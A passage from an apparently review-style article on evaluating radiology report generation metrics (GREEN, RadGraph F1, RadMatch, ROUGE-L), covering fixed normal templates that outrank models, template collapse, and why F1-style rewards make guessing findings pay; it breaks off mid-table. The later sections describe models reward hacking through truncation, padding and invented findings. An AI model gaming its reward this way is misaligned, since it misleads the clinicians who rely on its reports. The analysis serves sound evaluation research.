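GREEN's 0.16 on MetricEval-BodyCT is far below the 0.70 correlation it had in an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, who compared eight scores with clinicians' ratings of 175 chest CT reports. GREEN had the highest correlation in that study, followed by RadGraph F1 at 0.53. The general text scores had between 0.26 and 0.35.

Some of the gap arises because Sharma and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's tau. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a tau of about 0.51. The reports also differ. Sharma and colleagues used reports from seven models, picking the 25 from each on which the eight scores disagreed most, whereas the candidates in MetricEval-BodyCT are lightly damaged copies of the reference, and most of their errors are minor. GREEN may well separate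 a poor CT report from a decent one but fail to separate two decent ones. Separating decent reports becomes the more important task as models improve.

### Writing style at six hospitals

Most validation data come from American hospitals, and agreement there may not hold where radiologists write differently. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven scores on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 each from hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports used many abbreviations, such as "r/o" for "rule out", and the German ones had been machine-translated.

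GPT-4 first rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR without changing its content, then introduced errors into a few lines to produce the candidate report. Each score was calculated twice for the candidate, once against the original report and once against the restyled one. The errors were the same both times, so a score unaffected by style would not change.

Six of the seven scores improved at all six hospitals when the styles matched. FineRadScore, run with GPT-4 as its judge, showed no significant change at any of them. The table gives the average t-statistic (the mean change divided by its standard error), which measures how consistent a change was rather than how large. The last two columns give the lowest and highest Spearman correlations with human error counts among the six hospitals.

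| Score | Average t-statistic | Correlation, original style | Correlation, matched style |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | −27.2 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| BERTScore | −29.7 | −0.28 to 0.17 | −0.33 to 0.07 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | −22.2 | −0.25 to 0.19 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| RadGraph F1 | −13.7 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| CheXbert similarity | −6.3 | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| FineRadScore | −1.1 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

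BLEU-2 scores tended to rise with the number of errors at every hospital, even when the report styles matched. Report length may be responsible here too. A long report with four altered lines can share a larger proportion of its words with the reference than a short report with two. The American reports were longer than average, and their candidates had the most errors, 138 in 40 reports.

Comparing models across hospitals can mislead developers. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR could score worse at a hospital in Taipei only because radiologists there write "Rt" for "right". Matching the report styles first helps somewhat. FineRadScore's correlation rose at five of the six hospitals but fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in Saudi Arabia.

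The differences between individual hospitals deserve less weight because, with 40 reports per site, chance can move a correlation by about 0.3 in either direction. An internist and a radiology resident counted the errors, each reading half of the reports alone. GPT-4 had created the errors by altering lines, which suits FineRadScore because it counts incorrect lines. Banerjee and colleagues warn that candidate reports from other models might give different results.

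### How far radiologists agree with each other

Radiologists don't fully agree with one another, so a score can't be expected to match them perfectly. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the tau between two radiologists reading the same candidate reports was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for significant ones. They mostly agreed that a report contained errors but often disagreed about whether those errors were significant. Agreement was highest on invented findings and wrong measurements (0.82 each) and much lower on comparisons with earlier scans (0.42).

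Chest X-ray readers also disagree about which errors are significant. Ostmeier and colleagues found that two ReXVal radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, when the reports averaged only 1.17 such errors. The paper gives 0.81 as the radiologists' agreement on total errors but also mentions a range of 0.48 to 0.64 for the same reports. GREEN, at 0.63, is about as good as a radiologist by the lower range but falls well short of the 0.81 figure. On RadPref, agreement was 0.77 for significant errors and 0.89 for all errors.

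On significant CT errors, RadMatch's correlation with radiologists' counts is 0.45, above the 0.40 between radiologists, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a radiologist or the best score possible. If each radiologist's count is a shared judgement plus individual noise, and two radiologists' counts correlate at r, then a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate at √r with each of them, because only one side of the comparison is noisy. For r = 0.40 that is 0.63, and for r = 0.69 it is 0.83. The rule applies to ordinary correlations and only approximately to tau, but it suggests that a score could exceed 0.45. On all CT errors, where radiologists are more consistent, RadMatch reaches 0.53, clearly below the correlation between radiologists.

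Ostmeier and colleagues also ran a small test in which the radiologists had the image. Two radiologists compared two model-written reports for each of 100 chest X-rays and chose the one they preferred. In the cases where they agreed, GREEN scored the preferred report higher 62% of the time (95% interval 49% to 75%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

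## Choosing models by score, and the test of a fixed normal report

A score can shape the reports doctors eventually see even if it is never used in training. A developer who tests ten models and keeps the highest-scoring one has optimised for that score, and the choice favours whatever the score overrates.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose a model's score S is its true quality Q plus an error E, the amount by which the score overrates it. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, a model with score S is overrated on average by

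expected E = S × variance of E / (variance of Q + variance of E)

If quality and error vary equally, on average half of a model's lead over the mean score is error. The best score among ten such models averages 2.18 standard deviations of quality above the mean, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. Picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random, which would give average quality, but the model with the highest quality would average 1.54 above the mean. With a hundred models, the top scorer's average error grows to 1.77.

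Some of E comes from chance in a small validation set, and testing on new patients corrects for it. The rest is systematic and recurs on every test set, as with BLEU's credit for stock phrases. Detecting it requires a held-out metric (one not used in training or selection) that doesn't have the same weakness.

The rule that Guo and colleagues use to pick checkpoints in REVA-PO is a good example. After each pass through the training data, they calculate

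validation score = (sum of the language scores + 0.1 × RadGraph F1) / (number of language scores + 1)

The language scores are BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. A gain of 0.10 in RadGraph F1 counts only as much as a gain of 0.01 in ROUGE-L, so the choice of checkpoint depends almost entirely on wording. A larger weight on RadGraph F1 might not help much, because RadGraph F1, like BLEU and ROUGE-L, scores Candidate C (normal template) above Candidate A (correct paraphrase). None of the three would make the rule less likely to choose a checkpoint that writes templates. The checkpoint that Guo and colleagues selected also scored well on label F1, which was not in the rule, so the selection may not have gone wrong in their case.

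### One report for every patient

Choosing a report by its score can produce competitive results without a model or an image. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, searched the training reports for the one that scored highest against all the others, then used it for every test patient. On IU-Xray, the report chosen for its BLEU-4 scored 0.130, while three models the team trained on the same data scored between 0.094 and 0.107. The fixed report also had higher label accuracy, at 0.910 compared with at most 0.874 for the models, although it did slightly worse on ROUGE.

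When Babar and colleagues selected the report by label accuracy instead, accuracy stayed at 0.910 but BLEU-4 fell to 0.067. They also built a report from the most frequent words in the training set, joined along common word pairs. It had the best BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 of any method compared, though they describe such reports as "grammatically incorrect and semantically meaningless".

A fixed normal report can score well on label accuracy because the metric counts agreement on absent findings. Candidate C gets 12 of the 14 CheXpert labels right, an accuracy of 0.86, but its F1 is 0. About 70% of the IU-Xray reports are normal, which further raises a fixed normal report's accuracy.

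Babar and colleagues then shuffled each trained model's reports among the test patients. For the image-captioning model Show, Attend and Tell, BLEU-4 fell from 0.105 to 0.088 and accuracy from 0.870 to 0.862. Most of the differences across models were not statistically significant, so the models were barely using the X-ray, and a reader could hardly tell this from the scores. However, all these models are several generations old, and one might expect newer ones to beat a fixed report easily.

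### How the template experiment worked

Corbière and colleagues tested that expectation in 2026 with 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models on seven public datasets. They scored the reports with RadMatch, their count of clinically significant errors, using the open model Gemma 4 31B as the judge. They did 30 chest X-ray runs and 41 CT runs; not every CT model ran on every CT dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Studies tested |
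|---|---|---|
| Merlin-CT | Abdominal CT | 5,125 |
| AMOS-MM | Abdominal and pelvic CT | 399 |
| CT-RATE | Chest CT | 1,549 |
| CTRG-Chest | Chest CT | 362 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 2,347 |
| IU-Xray | Chest X-ray | 590 |
| CheXpert Plus | Chest X-ray | 62 |

For each dataset, Corbière and colleagues made one normal template from the normal reports in the training data and used it unchanged for every test patient. For the three X-ray collections, they used the normal findings section that was most often repeated word for word. In MIMIC-CXR, that text accounts for 1,136 of 62,101 normal sections. For the two chest CT sets, they grouped normal reports that shared many three-word sequences and took the most frequent report from the largest group. For the abdomen, they combined the most common normal sentence for each section or organ, leaving out sex-specific lines so that the text could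 apply to anyone.

After seeing a first set of scores, they made one change, dropping the last sentence of the MIMIC-CXR template, a pertinent negative that only 5% of the test references contain. They calculated that the omission could have added at most 0.05 errors per report to the template's count, too little to affect the results below.

### Where each score ranks the template

The table shows the template's rank among the methods tested on each CT dataset, where 1 is best. Including the template, there were 12 methods on CT-RATE and 11 on each of the other datasets.

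| Score | CT-RATE | CTRG-Chest | AMOS-MM | Merlin-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BLEU-4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| RadCliQ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| GREEN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 12 | 11 | – | – |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RadMatch, recall | 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 |

A developer who chose a chest CT system by ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1, GREEN or RadCliQ would therefore choose the fixed normal report, which is the same for every scan. Zhang and colleagues use RadCliQ to rank X-ray models on their leaderboard. CheXbert F1 ranks the fixed report last on both chest datasets because a normal report has no positive labels for abnormalities.

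GREEN ranks the template highly because it gives credit for normal findings, which CT references list at length. Competitors have already made use of this. The system in *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* adds stock normal sentences to its reports, and it came second in the 2024 AMOS-MM challenge, where GREEN was the official score. In one example, the finished report describes prostate calcifications and also states that the uterus is normal.

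### Is the high rank deserved?

Of the 41 CT runs, 38 were statistically worse than the fixed normal template, by up to 3.25 significant errors per report. Only two runs beat it, both on CT-RATE. One was from NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CT and the other from nnFoundationViT, which pairs a pretrained CT encoder with a language model. On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT was level with the template.

The table shows selected results on CT-RATE. Errors are averaged per report, and recall is the share of the reference's significant findings that a report conveys without a major mistake.

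| Method | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated | All significant errors | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.384 | 0.250 |
| nnFoundationViT | 1.34 | 0.57 | 1.91 | 0.358 | 0.398 |
| Empty report | 2.09 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 | 0.116 | 0.448 |
| HoloCT-4B | 1.59 | 0.60 | 2.19 | 0.239 | 0.421 |
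| CT-CHAT | 1.77 | 0.47 | 2.24 | 0.153 | 0.347 |
| BTB3D | 1.81 | 2.05 | 3.86 | 0.135 | 0.299 |

Corbière and colleagues also scored an empty report for reference. It leaves 2.09 significant errors on CT-RATE, almost the same as the template's 2.11, and the two tie exactly on CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM. The template does well on errors because it contains almost no statements that could be wrong. Its recall is 0.116 on CT-RATE, 0.010 on Merlin-CT and zero on the other two CT sets, and what little it has should come from normal statements that answer a clinical question. On ROUGE-L, the empty report scores 0 and the template 0.448, and that whole difference comes from wording that removes no significant errors.

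The template's low error count and high text scores therefore have different causes, and it is partly a coincidence that it does well on both. The models make more errors than the template because the unsupported findings they add outnumber the extra real findings they report. On CTRG-Chest, NV-Reason-CT missed 0.38 fewer significant findings per report than the template but added 0.65 unsupported ones. ROUGE-L can't measure this trade-off, as its ranking of the real models on CT-RATE shows. NV-Reason-CT has the fewest errors and the highest recall but ranks seventh of the 11 models by ROUGE-L, while BTB3D has the most errors and ranks fifth.

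CheXbert F1 isn't a safe way to choose models either. It correctly gives a low score to a report that detects nothing, but on CT-RATE it ranks the template last, below BTB3D, which makes 1.75 more significant errors per report than the template does.

### Findings that follow habit

Some of the invented findings have little to do with the scan. CT-CHAT, a chat model for chest CT, reports atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference report mentions it and in 49% of the others. The figures for emphysema are 65% and 58%, and for lung nodules 64% and 60%. NV-Reason-CT reports atelectasis in 47% of the studies whose reference report mentions it and 11% of the others, so its statements depend on the patient.

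If 25% of patients have atelectasis, a patient's probability of having it rises to 59% when NV-Reason-CT reports it, but only to 28% when CT-CHAT does. A doctor therefore learns almost nothing when CT-CHAT reports atelectasis. Yet CT-CHAT makes only 0.47 unsupported significant claims per report, fewer than nnFoundationViT. RadMatch's rules probably class many of CT-CHAT's habitual findings as routine, so even the count of significant errors understates how often it reports findings out of habit.

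Merlin, an abdominal CT model, states that the patient has had a hysterectomy in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those whose reference report describes a prostate. In the studies that describe a prostate, the reference report is enough to show that the statement is false, without the image. Claims that an organ has been removed make up over 90% of Merlin's significant claims that the reference doesn't support. Merlin still has the third-highest ROUGE-L score of the ten models on this dataset, above both the template and NV-Reason-CT.

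A plausible explanation is that the training reports often mention surgical history, and the model learned from the surrounding text when to mention it. Corbière and colleagues call such claims "priors", but did not trace this one's source in training.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The template's advantage depends on how much weight an unsupported finding gets. Corbière and colleagues recalculated the results with different values for that weight, keeping the weight of a missed finding at 1.

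| Weight on an unsupported finding | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT runs that beat the template, of 41 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A weight below 1 can be argued for because a radiologist who edits a draft can delete a false sentence but has to notice a missing finding without help. But a false sentence may send the radiologist looking for something that isn't there, or persuade one who is in a hurry. Corbière and colleagues propose a study that measures reading and editing time, which would be a better basis for the weight than either argument. Even with a weight of 0.25, more than two thirds of the runs fail to beat the template.

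The comparison also relies on the reference report, which may omit real abnormalities. The best run on Merlin-CT would tie with the template if just 3% of its unsupported significant claims were no longer counted as errors. The figure is 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM. These percentages would be about half as large if the claims were true findings missing from the reference, because each one would remove an error from the model and add a missed finding to the template. Radiologists' omissions could therefore easily reverse the result on Merlin-CT. On AMOS-MM, about a third of the best run's unsupported claims would have to be true, which is less plausible but still possible given how often reports omit findings.

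Another caveat is that the template comes from the same hospitals as the test reports, while many of the models were trained on data from elsewhere. The template beat the model in all 27 CT runs that used a dataset the model had not trained on, and in 11 of the other 14. None of the models tested on CTRG-Chest had trained on it, and that dataset supplies only reduced-quality images and machine-translated reports. The template's first places there are therefore weaker evidence than those on CT-RATE, where seven of the 11 models had trained on the dataset. The models also received no earlier scans, although the reference reports often describe changes since a previous scan. Ignoring errors that concerned only such changes altered one outcome, putting nnFoundationViT ahead of the template on Merlin-CT.

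Chest X-ray models did better. On MIMIC-CXR, the template left 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.08 for CheXagent-2, 2.27 for CheXOne and 2.28 for MAIRA-2. These three models conveyed 42% to 49% of the significant findings. Three models also beat the template on CheXpert Plus, but the size of their lead is uncertain because only 62 studies were tested. No model was statistically better than the template on IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy and the template leaves only 0.38 errors per report. Corbière and colleagues suggest publishing the template's error count with every benchmark so that readers can see how hard the benchmark is.

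Choosing a model by ROUGE-L would have done little harm on MIMIC-CXR. ROUGE-L ranks the template seventh of 11 methods and MAIRA-2 first, and MAIRA-2 makes only 0.20 more errors per report than CheXagent-2. Selection by a text score seems to work worst where models detect little and sentences describing normal findings make up much of the reference report, as on chest CT.

### Scores that hide lost vocabulary

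A trained model can behave much like a template. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* and measured it in five systems on CT-RATE. SAMF, which combines features from single slices and the whole scan, had the highest ROUGE-L, at 0.388. But its F1 on CT-RATE's abnormality labels was 0.097, and it never detected any of the rarest quarter of abnormalities. The team's own system, CLarGen, had a ROUGE-L of 0.298 and an F1 of 0.486. Anyone choosing by ROUGE-L would therefore have picked the model that detected least.

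Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also calculated an effective vocabulary, the number of equally common words that would be as hard to predict as the words in the reports. It was 296 for the radiologists, 279 for CLarGen and 114 for SAMF. The F1 comparison somewhat favours CLarGen, because it includes a classifier trained to detect labelled abnormalities. That advantage doesn't explain SAMF's poor F1 score, which was also well below those of the three other systems.

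The same problem can arise within a single model when someone chooses its decoding method, the rule that turns token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search extends several partial reports at once and keeps the most probable ones. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) compared six decoding settings for one fine-tuned model on 2,000 chest X-ray studies from ReXGradient-160K. The table shows four of them.

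| Decoding | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | RaTEScore | Distinct reports | Erased terms | New sex-linked terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.3% | 32 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.5% | 35 | 3 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 36.3% | 17 | 41 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 97.1% | 4 | 45 |

All three text scores are highest with greedy decoding or beam search. But the setting with the best scores produced only about ten different reports for 2,000 patients, so 0.5% of its reports were distinct, compared with 82% of the radiologists' reports. With greedy decoding and beam search, the model used only 22 to 38 distinct terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary.

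The "erased terms" column counts words that lost their link with the patient's sex in the generated reports. For each word, Parikh and colleagues take the logarithm of its frequency in women's reports divided by its frequency in men's, then divide that by its standard error to get z. A word counts as erased if z is above 2 or below -2 in the radiologists' reports but between -1 and 1 in the generated ones, and the shift is statistically significant. Erased words included "mastectomy", which radiologists write mostly about women, and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator more common in men's reports.

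Sampling brought words back but also created links that the reference reports lack. Pneumothorax was almost equally common in reference reports for men and women (z = 0.15), but low-temperature sampling linked it strongly to men (z = −5.69). Some of the recovered vocabulary must therefore be wrong, and the lower scores for sampling may partly reflect real errors. The study has no radiologists' error counts to settle this, and Parikh and colleagues say that clinicians still need to check whether the erased words correspond to important omissions. Variety would also be a poor measure for choosing models, because random reports are varied too.

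Parikh and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaVA-Rad, a model built for chest X-ray reports. On ReXGradient-160K, 45.7% of its reports were distinct with greedy decoding and 91.1% with sampling, and the number of erased terms fell from 19 to 11. The text scores of the two settings differed by no more than 2%, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had almost no reason to prefer either setting.

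## When inventing a finding raises the expected score

A report can be wrong about a finding in two opposite ways. Invented disease means reporting an abnormality that the image does not show, like the atelectasis in Candidate D. Invented normality means reporting something abnormal as normal, like "No pleural effusion" in Candidate C. A model that is uncertain about a finding risks one error or the other, and the scoring method determines which risk lowers the expected score less.

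The argument that a score can teach a model to invent disease goes as follows:

1. The program computes the score from two texts, so a lucky guess earns as much as a finding read from the image.
2. A model that is unsure about a finding must either assert it or stay silent.
3. Training moves the model towards whichever choice scores better on average.
4. For a common finding, the better choice can be to assert it without good evidence.

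The last step depends on the break-even probability, meaning how likely a finding must be before asserting it raises the expected score.

### Three break-even probabilities

In the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the denominator equals the number of findings the candidates assert plus the number the references contain. Suppose a model considers asserting one more finding, which has probability p of being in the reference. The assertion adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and it adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises if

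2p / 1 > F, or p > F/2

where F is the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that F/2 is the best cut-off for a calibrated classifier, one whose 30% predictions come true 30% of the time. At an F1 of 0.5 the cut-off is 0.25, so three in four assertions made right at the cut-off are false. Assertions well above it are right more often, so this is not the error rate for all of the model's findings.

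The break-even point for GREEN is worked out here and does not come from the paper that introduced the score. Suppose the rest of a report has M matched findings and E significant errors, so that its score is G = M/(M + E). One more finding is in doubt, and the reference mentions it only if it is present. If it is present, asserting it adds a match where silence would add an error, a gain of 1/(M + E + 1). If it is absent, asserting it adds an error where silence would add nothing, a loss of G/(M + E + 1). Asserting pays if

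p × 1 > (1 − p) × G, or p > G/(1 + G)

At a G of 0.3, the break-even probability is about 0.23, and again roughly three in four assertions made at that probability are false. Lipton and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for the Jaccard index, which divides true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

If a metric simply counts errors, asserting a finding that is present with probability p adds 1 − p errors on average, and leaving it out adds p. If both kinds of error count equally, asserting the finding improves the expected score only when p is above one half, however good or bad the rest of the report is.

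| Current F1 or GREEN | Break-even, F1 | Break-even, GREEN | Break-even, error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under F1 and GREEN, the worse a model is, the more it gains from guessing. Suppose a finding has a 0.4 probability of being present. If the rest of the report has two matches and no errors, asserting the finding gives an expected GREEN of 0.80, while omitting it gives 0.87. If the rest has two matches and two errors, asserting it gives 0.48 and omitting it gives 0.46, so only the worse report gains from including the finding.

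*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists CheXbert F1 scores between 0.276 and 0.571 for eight systems on MIMIC-CXR. If these are all micro averages, the break-even probabilities range from 0.14 to 0.29.

### Guessing without looking

Suppose 25% of patients have a pleural effusion and a model cannot distinguish them from the others. If it never reports an effusion, its F1 for that label is 0. Its expected F1 rises to 0.33 if it reports one in a random half of the patients, and to 0.40 if it reports one in every patient. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information about a label maximises its expected F1 by predicting the label for every case, however rare it is.

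How far this applies to reports depends on how F1 is averaged across labels. Macro F1 gives each label its own cut-off, so blindly asserting even a rare finding raises the expected score. Micro F1 uses one cut-off for all labels. With a pooled F1 of 0.5, for example, blindly asserting a finding raises the expected score if 30% of patients have it, but lowers the score if only 2% do.

Lipton and colleagues used a system to assign subject terms to biomedical articles. When they chose cut-offs to maximise macro F1, the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The predictions that maximised micro F1 showed no such irregularities.

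Common findings are also likely to be invented under GREEN. Ostmeier and colleagues give a sample summary of errors by a system with an average GREEN of 0.23, which lists "Small right pleural effusion" as the most representative invented finding. A GREEN of 0.23 implies a break-even probability of about 0.19, and the probability of a common finding could exceed that with little support from the image. The sample doesn't show why the system invented effusions, though, and a model can also learn to do this from ordinary supervised training.

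### Why word overlap favours invented normality

Under BLEU or ROUGE, a model gets the highest expected score from the sentence that shares the most words with the reference reports it might be compared against. This favours normal findings, because radiologists describe them in stock phrases, while descriptions of disease vary with its size and position.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an effusion but knows neither its size nor its side. If there is one, the reference says "small" or "moderate", then "left", "right" or "bilateral", then "pleural effusion", with all six combinations equally likely. If there is none, it says "No pleural effusion". The expected ROUGE-L scores for three possible sentences are:

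| Sentence | If effusion present | If absent | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Small left pleural effusion | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The best-scoring sentence denies an effusion that is more likely than not. The probability of an effusion would have to exceed 68% for the vague "Pleural effusion" to have a higher expected score than the denial, and 85% for a guess at the size and side to do so. If the size and side were known, the break-even point would be 50%, so the bias towards normality comes from uncertainty about these details. This may help explain why the image-blind reports that Babar and colleagues tested scored so well on BLEU-4.

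GREEN can favour inventing either the presence or the absence of a finding. Its low break-even point applies to findings that references mention only when they are present. Many references mention pneumothorax whether or not it is present, so the model can also earn a match by denying it. Either answer then adds one match if right and one error if wrong, which puts the break-even point at one half. Since most patients have no pneumothorax, denying it usually gives the higher expected score. CheXbert F1 does not reward denials in this way.

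### What silence and hedging count for

The first step of the argument holds for every score described so far, but it makes p the probability that the reference mentions the finding, which can differ from the probability that the image shows it. If radiologists leave 43.8% of enlarged hearts unmentioned, as the re-examined CheXpert X-rays suggested, then when a model gives an enlarged heart a 60% probability, the reference has only a 34% chance of mentioning it. A plain error count would then favour leaving out a finding that is probably real, while F1 at 0.5 would favour including it.

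The second step is too simple, because besides asserting a finding or not mentioning it, a model can deny it or hedge. Hedging often makes no difference to the score. Chen and colleagues count CheXbert's "uncertain" label as positive, so "possible effusion" scores the same as "effusion". RadMatch distinguishes the two, but it counts any hedge about a critical finding in the reference report as a failure to report that finding.

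Judges also differ in how they treat findings that a checklist doesn't mention. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, which saw only the checklist, then judged whether a sentence from a report was true. The team tried eight models as the judge on sentences such as "no pleural effusion", in cases where the radiologist's report supported the sentence but the checklist did not mention effusion. The share of these sentences accepted ranged from 1.0% to 97.0%, depending on the judge. A model trained against the judge that accepted the fewest would have good reason to state absent findings explicitly, while one trained against the judge that accepted the most could leave them out.

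### Whether training follows the average score

Some of the evidence for the third step comes from general question answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always has the better expected score. Models respond when the marking changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives an admission of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. With this reward, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

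Chen and colleagues trained a report model on a reward that combines CheXbert precision and recall in adjustable proportions. Putting more weight on recall made the model assert more findings, as the argument predicts. At the setting with the best F1, which put 70% of the weight on recall, recall was 0.656 and precision 0.505, compared with 0.396 and 0.546 without this reward. However, when the team added the same reward without comparing sampled reports in groups, precision rose from 0.392 to 0.590 and recall barely changed. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether precision or recall rises.

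The starting point also matters, because a model that already asserts too much should learn to assert less. Vosoughi and colleagues rewarded their checklist model whenever the judge's verdict on a sentence agreed with the report's labels. False-positive marks for effusion rose from 1% to 47%, while those for consolidation fell from 82% to 39%. In two of three runs, the model marked cardiomegaly on every image. The training images came in pairs, one with a given finding and one without, so always marking the finding earned the same average reward as never marking it.

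GRPO and DPO also don't follow the average score exactly. Suppose eight sampled reports on one X-ray are identical except that some mention an effusion. Their rewards take only two values, and the size of the gap between them cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A correct mention is then reinforced as strongly as a false one is penalised, and the break-even point becomes one half for any score. DPO also ignores the size of the gap, so the same holds when the two reports in a pair differ only in the effusion. Sampled reports normally differ in other ways, which makes the size of the gap matter again, so the true break-even point probably lies between the values in the table and one half.

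### Are uncertain findings common enough to matter?

The break-even point doesn't matter if a model is nearly always sure whether a finding is present. But a calibrated model can still be unsure, since calibration only means that its probabilities match how often findings are present. The chest X-ray models that Corbière and colleagues tested conveyed at most 60% of the significant findings on any of the three X-ray datasets, and the CT models at most 38%. Some of the missed findings may be confident mistakes, but it seems unlikely that most are.

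Kalai and colleagues note that later training can make models less calibrated, and reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. The argument does not strictly need calibrated probabilities, because a model only has to learn from its rewards the kinds of image for which asserting a finding tends to increase its score.

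### The clinical case for false alarms

A low break-even point can be medically sound. If a missed finding does three times as much harm as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any probability above 0.25, which is also the break-even point when F1 is 0.5. Chen and colleagues make the related point that recall matters more in screening, while precision matters more in diagnosis.

But a cut-off based on harm should depend on the disease and what happens next. As Lipton and colleagues note, the F1 cut-off depends instead on how well the classifier does on the whole batch. For the same patients, an F1 of 0.8 implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and an F1 of 0.2 implies nine times as bad. With micro F1, the cut-off is also the same for a pneumothorax as for a minor patch of atelectasis. An error count with chosen weights avoids both problems. If a false alarm has weight w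 and a miss has weight 1, the cut-off is w/(1 + w), and clinicians can argue about w directly.

### Rewards for a single report

The F/2 rule applies to F1 over a whole test set, but reinforcement learning rewards one report at a time. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) distinguishes the F1 of the expected counts, which the rule uses, from the expected value of F1. The difference is often small. If the rest of a report has one correct finding, one invented and one missed, its F1 is 0.5, and the exact break-even probability for adding another finding is 0.27, compared with 0.25 under the rule. The GREEN rule needs no correction because it is derived for a single report.

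The difference is larger for patients who may be entirely normal. *RadAgent* uses a reward that includes an F1 over the abnormal findings in each report, with half credit for partial matches. If neither the candidate nor the reference contains an abnormality, this F1 is undefined, and the programmer has to choose a value. Suppose a model has only one doubtful finding to report and the reference contains no other abnormalities. If the undefined case counts as 1, reporting the finding raises the expected reward only when its probability is above one half. If it counts as 0, omitting the finding scores 0 even when the patient is healthy, so reporting it raises the expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right.

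## What happened when the scores were used as training rewards

Early reinforcement learning on X-ray reports rewarded word overlap. Guo and colleagues use BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, as a reward and cite *Show, Describe and Conclude* as a precedent. In 2020, Yasuhide Miura and colleagues replaced word overlap with two rewards for clinical content. One counted the entities, such as "effusion", that the generated report shared with the reference. The other also checked whether the sentences containing those entities in the two reports were consistent. In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues rewarded agreement between the RadGraph graphs of the two reports.

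Training can raise a score without improving the reports, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In the experiments below, reports went wrong in three main ways. Some got shorter because the model left out findings (truncation). Some got longer because the model repeated itself (padding), which wastes the reader's time but adds no false statements. Others described abnormalities that the patient probably didn't have (invented findings).

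### Four rewards for the same model

Gundersen and colleagues trained one supervised model, RadVLM, separately on four rewards and tested each version on the same MIMIC-CXR images. One reward, GLEU, is a variant of BLEU that takes the lower of n-gram precision and recall, so it penalises reports that are too short or too long. All scores in the table except RadCliQ are out of 100, and length is the average number of characters.

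| Reward | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 26.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
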